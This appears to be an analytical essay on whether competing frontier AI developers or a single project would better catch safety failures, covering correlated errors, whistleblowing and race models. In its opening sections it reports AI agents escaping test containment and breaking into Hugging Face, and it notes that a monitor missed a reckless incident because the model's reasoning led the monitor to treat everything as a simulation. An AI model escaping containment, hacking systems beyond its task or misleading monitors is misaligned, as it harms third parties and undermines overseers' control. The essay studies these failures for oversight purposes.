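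If all the developers had merged, Hugging Face and METR would still exist, so victims would still notice some intrusions and the merged project could hire outside investigators. Anthropic's search is harder to replace. After an accident, the head of a single project could order every team to check its records, but the project that had the accident would also decide how hard to look and how much to publish. Anthropic had no part in OpenAI's accident, and could hope to look responsible by acting quickly.

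With more developers, there are also more accidents to find. Four companies were letting agents practise hacking in faulty test environments. A single project might have run fewer such tests and fixed the fault once. But it might also have used the same contractor for all its tests, with nobody else in a position to notice the fault.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test environment and did not involve Irregular. The break-in was therefore not part of the shared fault, and Anthropic's discovery was partly luck. Anthropic's staff were looking for agents that had escaped, as OpenAI's had, and found agents that its testers had accidentally let out. A search prompted by one kind of failure can turn up another, which is a reason to publish incident reports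 even if no rival is likely to have the identical problem.

### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose three developers examine an AI system and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, so that one developer's failure doesn't change the others' chances, all three will miss the flaw 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and ten developers would almost never all miss it.

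Now suppose that 20% of flaws are invisible to every developer, because all of them use methods that cannot detect flaws of that kind. To keep each developer's overall miss rate at 30%, each must miss 12.5% of the remaining flaws, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that n developers all miss a flaw is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ

which can never fall below 20%.

| Developers checking | All miss the flaw, if mistakes are independent | All miss the flaw, if 20% of flaws are invisible to everyone |
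|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Each developer misses 30% of flaws in both columns, so an overseer who looked at only one developer's record could not tell which column applied. In the last column, adding a second developer is worthwhile, but a third lowers the joint miss rate by only about one percentage point and a fifth by almost nothing. A new testing method that revealed half of the invisible flaws would help far more, cutting the three developers' joint miss rate to about 10%.

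Even the last column overstates what rivals would catch, because it is based on the assumption that they examine a system as thoroughly as its maker does. But in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could only send prompts to each other's finished models. Someone who built a secret loyalty into a model could choose a trigger that no rival would think to try.

### Why independent work can fail together

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing each answer by a vote among the programs' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

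Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million test cases. Six never failed, and all the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

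In a 1990 paper, Knight, Leveson and their colleague Susan Brilliant traced the faults. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes in different parts of the program that happened to cause failures on the same awkward inputs. Although the programmers had worked separately, several of them went wrong on the same hard parts of the problem. The researchers doubted that minor changes, such as having each team use a different programming language, would have helped much. Frontier developers could likewise overlook the same flaw because it is hard to see, even if they shared no staff, data or suppliers.

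Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all got the same 160 questions wrong on a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. If their errors had been independent, there would have been only about three such questions, even if every model had got 80% of the test wrong. The models also tended to choose the same wrong answers. A few of those answers may have been correct and the answer key mistaken, a known problem with such tests, but this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

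Kim and colleagues looked at far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards and a task in which models rated job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two of Meta's models agreed in 97% of such cases, which is unsurprising because one was built on a close relative of the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed in more than 99% of such cases, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more errors in common, which gives an overseer less reason to expect that the few developers at the frontier will catch one another's mistakes.

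Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Any two good models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much more two models agree than their accuracy would lead one to expect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.43. A score of 0 means that they agree no more often than independent models would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. Goel and colleagues then had language models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers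 controlled for the quality of the answers.

Panels of AI graders also share errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a work titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Nine judges would be equivalent to two independent ones if their errors had a correlation of about 0.44.

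These figures come from exam questions, not from searches for flaws in AI systems, so they don't measure how often OpenAI and Anthropic would overlook the same flaw. They still matter because developers now use AI for much of that searching. Anthropic had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that its wider search had flagged. It also tested a new monitor for reckless behaviour on the old incidents and found that the monitor would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. A monitor built on a rival's model might not have made this mistake. An overseer could test this by giving several developers' monitors the same transcripts and counting how often they all fail.

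### What the developers share

Rival developers have learned much of what they know about alignment from the same people. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led much of the work on training ChatGPT, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left within six months for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Some people who moved had resigned in protest, but most were changing jobs for ordinary reasons.

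Researchers who move between developers take their methods with them. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind jointly published an influential early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Nearly every developer later used some form of it. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the method can make models sycophantic. In the 2025 cross-evaluation, Anthropic found some sycophancy in every Anthropic and OpenAI model it tested except o3.

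That example also shows that developers can detect a flaw their models share, since both companies already had tests for sycophancy. The arithmetic above is discouraging only when the developers' tests all miss the shared flaw. Distillation could also spread flaws, because the new model may pick up the older one's mistakes.

Staff who move between developers can also make a rival a better critic. Someone who spent years at OpenAI will have a good idea of where its models are weak, although confidentiality agreements limit what they may tell a new employer.

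Shared investors affect a developer's motive to find a rival's faults more than its ability to find them. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and agreed the next month to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. These investors could lose money if one of their companies publicly embarrasses another. There is no sign that any of them has tried to prevent this, and the cross-evaluation went ahead although Google already owned part of Anthropic. An overseer should still check who has invested in each developer before relying on one's assessment of another.

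The developers also share computing suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to most of them. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider for years, signed a $38 billion contract in November 2025 to provide OpenAI with computing. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google. A security hole in one of these suppliers' systems could expose several developers at once, and they would not find it by testing each other's models. But sharing a chip supplier gives developers no particular reason to misjudge a model's behaviour in the same way, so these ties matter more for theft and outages than for mistakes about alignment.

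Outside testers are a more direct link, because their job is to find what developers miss. Irregular's mistake affected four companies. METR has investigated OpenAI's incident and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's, so a gap in its methods could affect both investigations. Sharing a tester also has an advantage, since Irregular could warn its other clients once Anthropic had found the fault. An overseer could keep that advantage and lower the risk by requiring each developer to use a second tester with different methods.

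## Does having several employers make it easier to speak out?

Supporters of having several developers argue that employees will speak out more readily if a rival might hire them afterwards. Employees can see managers decide to shorten a safety test, whereas a rival's testers can only prompt the finished model. In April 2025, for example, people inside OpenAI told journalists that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Their disclosure is one of 22 cases in *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies.

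### How rival employers could help a dissenter

The argument that having several employers makes it easier to speak out relies on four conditions. A worker who can get a similar job at a rival risks less by objecting. If the worker goes public with a technical warning, people at other developers know enough to judge whether it is sound. Those developers also gain from the bad publicity, so they have a reason to draw attention to the warning. Managers who fear losing many of their staff have to take objections seriously. The table adds a fifth condition, publication, which does not depend on having rivals.

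| Step | Does it need rival frontier developers? | What would remain with a single project |
|---|---|---|
| A dissenter can find other work | Partly | Universities, nonprofits and other technology companies, usually for less money and away from the frontier |
| Others can judge a technical warning | Partly | Academics and outside evaluators, if they have enough access |
| A competitor gains from publicity | Yes | Political opponents and campaigners, who know less about the technology |
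| The threat of departures gives staff bargaining power | Mostly | A weaker threat, because staff could not take their skills to a competitor |
| Someone publishes the warning | No | The press and the internet, unless the work is secret |

Even when there are several developers, a dissenter may find it hard to move from one to another. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe once had agreements not to recruit one another's staff, and in 2015 they paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over them. California refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, but Google DeepMind has reportedly used such contracts in Britain, lasting up to a year. A new employer can also replace a dissenter's salary more easily than the shares they give up, and an AI researcher's shares may be worth much more than the salary.

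### Leaving OpenAI for a rival

Anthropic has presented itself as the more safety-minded company since its founders quit OpenAI in 2021, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, became Anthropic's chief executive. Outsiders learned little from the departure at the time because neither side said much publicly about their disagreements.

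Anthropic's founders did create somewhere for later dissenters to go. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on aligning future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month and was soon doing similar research there, which fits the first step of the argument.

OpenAI's staff had shown their bargaining power six months earlier. When the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to quit unless he came back. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat credible. Altman returned within five days and most of the old board left. But the staff had used their power against the body meant to restrain the company, so an overseer cannot assume that employees with bargaining power will use it to make their employer more cautious. Platformer's *What aren't the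 OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that many of the staff also stood to make millions from their shares if OpenAI kept growing.

### The dispute over OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement, which required former employees never to criticise the company. OpenAI could cancel the shares already earned by anyone who refused to sign. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million, which AIWI puts at 85% of his family's net worth. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, so the public learned of it only when the news site Vox reported it in May. Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox report led OpenAI to back down, and rival developers had no visible part in that.

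In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to let staff report those concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts.

Platformer remarked on how little the signatories revealed. In the accompanying *New York Times* article, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first but later confirmed that it had run a small test before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed it. The letter may have been vague because its signatories were still bound by the confidentiality agreements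 they were complaining about.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October, and by December 2025 Anthropic was about to publish one too, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any complaint. AIWI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and email to work out who might have leaked to the press.

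### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter drew about a million views but did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. Outsiders could see no change at the company afterward.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained in *The New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that an advertising business would be tempted to exploit this. The public already knew about the advertisements, but Hitzig added an insider's judgement of where they would lead. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Anthropic tried to profit from the issue with Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbots that carry advertising, but it had made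 them before Hitzig spoke.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were gambling with people's lives. More than 100 million people saw the post within days. But he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he worried that competitive pressure would make it do so.

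The most informative statements came from people who were still employed at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two members of OpenAI's safety staff also said that the companies should slow down, according to the blogger paddo (2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). The OpenAI statements illustrate the second step of the argument, but the more striking confirmation came from Hubinger, who worked for the company Coxon had just left.

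Having several developers also helped Coxon because he had worked for two of them and could compare them as an insider. He does not seem to have relied on a rival's job offer. He said he was leaving the industry, and he gave up his Anthropic shares two months before he would have owned them, though he kept some OpenAI shares. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers and did not join a rival either.

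Coxon's effect is hard to judge. On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce a safety bill the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). LaCasse reported that, according to people close to the negotiations, Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). That seems doubtful, because the bill was nearly ready two days after he resigned. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

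Four days after Coxon left, Anthropic promised to admit embedded assessors. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributed his change of mind to the growing use of AI to build AI and to the Hugging Face break-in. He did not list Coxon's resignation as a reason. The size of Coxon's audience also doesn't show that he was right. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Leike had given much the same warning to about six million viewers, and that public anger about data centres had grown a great deal since then.

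All three resignations revealed more about what insiders believed than about what the companies had done. Anonymous sources have been more specific. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke to journalists anonymously, six of them at OpenAI and five at xAI. These insiders disclosed the shortened safety tests and a Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. An overseer can investigate claims like these, but can check little in a resignation letter about the fate of the world. Anonymous sources depend mainly on a free press and on their employer failing to trace them, though knowing that a rival might hire them if they were caught could make the risk easier to accept.

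### When employees of rival developers sign together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed.

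Signing this letter carried little risk for most employees, so it should not be counted as whistleblowing. Amodei signed it himself, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was useful because it showed each company that senior people at the others might accept a common limit. In September, several chief executives publicly backed slowing down. A single project would have had less need for such a letter, because it would have had no domestic competitors to reassure.

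Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, and Anthropic refused. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed another joint letter, this one supporting such limits, which took more courage because their own employers were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their complaint that officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Because Anthropic had rivals, some informed people outside the company supported its position, but the Pentagon could also turn to another supplier.

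### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law specifically to protect AI whistleblowers. It protects safety warnings only if they concern catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The new protections cover reports to managers or public authorities by employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon's job was to train models, and he complained on X, so SB 53 would probably not have protected him.

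The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, which since August 2026 has included breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025 the EU opened a secure online channel for reports about AI companies. Under the Directive, an employer that penalises someone after a report has to prove it had another reason, which matters because retaliation is hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the two were unconnected, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove otherwise. But the Directive is of little use to someone who works in San Francisco, where much of the frontier work takes place.

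America has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is not illegal. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes over retaliation into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. By late August Congress had passed neither. In September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and dozens of allies cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter urging the Senate to set binding safety standards, but they left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands (ARI 2026).

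These laws would work in much the same way for the staff of a private monopoly. But for the staff of a secret state project, telling the public could be a crime.

### Speaking out from a classified project

People who work on classified projects need a security clearance, which the government can revoke. The Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Later rules forbid agencies from revoking a clearance to punish whistleblowing, but an employee's appeal stays largely inside the executive branch. An AI researcher who lost a clearance today could still work for a developer whose projects do not require one, but if all frontier work were classified, losing it would end the researcher's career in the field.

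A state project would probably also employ many contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, says that federal law protects contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She thinks this protection could help in an AGI project, although a worker might struggle to prove that an uncertain danger was specific enough. The law does not cover contractors for the intelligence agencies. Congress gave those contractors some protection in 2018, but they must rely on inspectors general and agency heads, whereas other contractors can eventually go to court. Staff would therefore have weaker rights if an intelligence agency ran the project.

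In 2013 Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the National Security Agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Three months earlier, the director of national intelligence had told a Senate committee that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. A federal appeals court found the programme unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it the same year. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since. The act does not allow defendants to argue that a disclosure served the public. The House Intelligence Committee later concluded that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that he had damaged national security.

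Snowden could make himself heard without a rival agency because the documents he leaked were proof enough. But an AI researcher with a similar warning might have only a technical judgement to offer, and if all the work were done in a single classified project, nobody outside it could check that judgement.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project much more quietly. He had joined the work at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that their file on him contained errors, and they let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. He had a university post in Liverpool to return to, but he still could not speak freely, and he published a full account of his reasons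 only in 1985. The project carried on, and most of the people working on it did not know that a colleague had left in protest.

### What happens to a developer when its critics leave?

When employees can easily leave, a bad developer can also become worse. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so it hears fewer complaints just when it needs them. OpenAI is a plausible example. It dissolved Leike's team after he and co-founder Ilya Sutskever left, and AIWI counts two dedicated safety teams that OpenAI disbanded in under two years. Leike could go on improving the safety of Anthropic's models, but he could no longer argue with OpenAI's managers from inside the company. If the greatest danger comes from the most careless developer, the public could be less safe when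 cautious people leave it for the most careful one.

Hirschman also saw that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how hard the critics are to replace. OpenAI's managers gave way to nearly the whole staff in 2023, but they have carried on without a handful of safety researchers. Merging the developers might not keep critics inside either, since a disillusioned employee could still retire or change industries, as Coxon planned to.

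Dissenters can also start companies that join the race. Anthropic's founders built a competitor that has since caught up with OpenAI, and Sutskever founded another AI company within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Coxon said that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Amodei responds that a careful company can succeed commercially and start a race to the top. A new developer gives an overseer another company to compare and another group of insiders who might talk, but also another company to watch. But very few dissenters could raise the billions of dollars that a new frontier developer now needs.

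### Would a formal dissent channel do as well?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a state project give technical staff, including contractors, a formal way to challenge safety decisions. Her model is the Differing Professional Opinions process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An employee submits an objection, and a three-person panel reviews it, ideally made up of experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the result. She would let a surrogate argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous, and she wants the process to settle disputes rather than just inform managers of them.

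This has a clear advantage over resigning, because the panel could examine secret evidence that no journalist or rival would see. It might well have dealt better with Coxon's worries than a post on X did. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors that other organisations run, whereas a panel inside an AGI project would be judging its own employer, under leaders who might have promised the president a result by a certain date. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing dissent channels, and that nobody has tested whether whistleblower law covers people who use them.

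In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 Manhattan Project colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it.

A dissent that leaders read may still not reach the legislature. In July 2021 about two dozen American diplomats used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that Kabul could soon fall to the Taliban. The secretary of state read their cable, and the city fell a month later. Members of Congress saw the cable only after threatening him with contempt, almost two years after it was sent. A legislature that created a single AI project could avoid such delays by requiring the project to send every formal dissent to one of its committees with the necessary clearances. It could require the same of private developers, whose staff could still leave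 for a rival.

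## How far does competition make developers cut corners?

Having several developers gives an overseer more to compare and critics somewhere else to work, but it also gives each company a reason to hurry. According to Axios, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 thought that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. If they are right, competition causes some of the developers' mistakes, even though it also helps outsiders find them.

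### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a team that skimps on safety is more likely to win and more likely to regret it.

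Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting precautions seldom changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/µ. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

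se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is larger than en, teams choose complete safety.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1 and there is no disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Only the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) matters, so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams have a 20% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, agreeing on common aims or merging.

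The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. These figures follow from the paper's formulas, with e = 1 throughout.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

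Extra teams do the most harm when a team can easily overtake its rivals by cutting precautions. When skill matters much more (µ = 10), extra teams make no difference if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They slightly reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Extra teams also matter little when disaster is already very likely with two. At µ = 0.2, if no team knows any team's capability, the probability of disaster is 90% with two teams and 96% with five.

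In the model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution, since it would win anyway. This overstates the case for consolidation, because a real monopolist may still face pressure from an impatient government or investors.

### When rivals know how close they are

The bottom row of the table shows that with two teams and µ = 2, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33% when each team learns its own capability, and to 42% when each also learns the other's. This counts against the argument that having several developers is better because it produces information.

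When every team has full information, the most capable team wins, but it has to cut its precautions until its closest rival would rather lose than take the extra risk needed to win. It does this by choosing a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 1, the winner's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead is at least as large as e, the winner can be completely safe and still win.

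Real developers know a good deal about one another's capabilities, because anyone can test a public model. In Artificial Analysis's October ranking, Anthropic's best model was one point ahead of OpenAI's. In the theoretical model, a known lead that small would leave the leader almost no room for caution.

But in the model, the information that does harm is about capability, and an overseer mostly wants to compare safety. A regulator could collect developers' incident reports and security records in confidence without telling any of them how advanced a rival's unreleased model was. Information can also help when enmity is low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 72% if each team knows only its own capability and 35% if both know everything. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when the race is close and enmity is high.

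### What the result depends on

The result depends mainly on two assumptions, that the first team to finish takes the prize and that every precaution slows a team down. If coming second were nearly as good as winning, e would be low and teams would have less reason to skip precautions. If customers would pay more for a safer system, precautions could help a team win.

The model also has no regulator. If a regulator could enforce a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster would be no more than 10% however many teams there were. The teams can't make agreements either, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could. And the teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, which no real developer does.

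In the model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, so in one respect it understates the danger of having many developers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before any developer had won the race, and a developer in fifth place could have had the same accident.

### One optimist is enough

More developers can mean more danger even if none of them is trying to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Suppose that n developers could each release a technology that would do more harm than good, and that each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

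1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of making an unsafe release, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with one developer, 27% with three, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Even a single unsafe release can't be undone if it puts model weights online, because nobody can recall them.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

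The formula overstates the danger if developers' judgements are not independent. Five developers who think alike have fewer than five separate chances to go wrong, so the common-cause errors that make rivals poor at checking each other also make the unilateralist's curse milder.

If five developers merged into one project whose judgment was as good as each of theirs had been, the risk in this example would fall from 41% to 10%. The merger would do more harm than good only if the new project were more than about four times as likely to err as each company had been. But a merger of American developers would leave Chinese developers free to release whatever they liked.

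Without merging, developers could also reduce the risk by sharing their evidence before any of them acts. Even without communicating, each could ask what it would think if it knew that everyone else had decided against the release. In one of the paper's examples, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is above zero by at least one standard deviation of its usual error. According to *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, actors who make this kind of allowance largely avoid the problem, and some firms already seem to make it.

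*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends most unilateral action. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is weaker when a mistake would be irreversible.

The arithmetic also applies when any one member of a group can block a plan. If a voluntary slowdown needed all five developers, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it would have a 41% chance of failing.

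### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks describing the precautions they intend to take as their models become more dangerous, and some of these frameworks now make allowances for competition. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every developer followed this rule, careful developers could weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly more protective than those of the least careful developer.

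Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its framework as an improvement based on more than two years' experience. But the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

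Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, which means it gave up the pledge because of a situation it expected to face. A race could begin this way even if every company would prefer to avoid one.

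Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer thought it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with models this capable can make such an argument. It would then delay, if necessary, until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

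This leaves out the situation in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, so Sabina Nong's claim that the company would consider a pause only if its competitors did the same is slightly too strong. But Anthropic doesn't promise to pause, and in the race model a close rival makes a leader cut its precautions. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. An overseer with access to all the developers could help by telling a cautious leader when it had time to spare.

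An Anthropic employee pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that older versions of Anthropic's policy had always warned that the company might revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. He asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

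Competition may be partly an excuse. A company can more easily blame its rivals than admit that keeping a promise would now hurt its business, although a pause would hurt it largely because rivals would get ahead. A company can also loosen its safety framework without skipping a precaution. Employees did report that OpenAI had cut safety tests from months to days in 2025. But Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest, said that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead.

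### The appeals of September 2026

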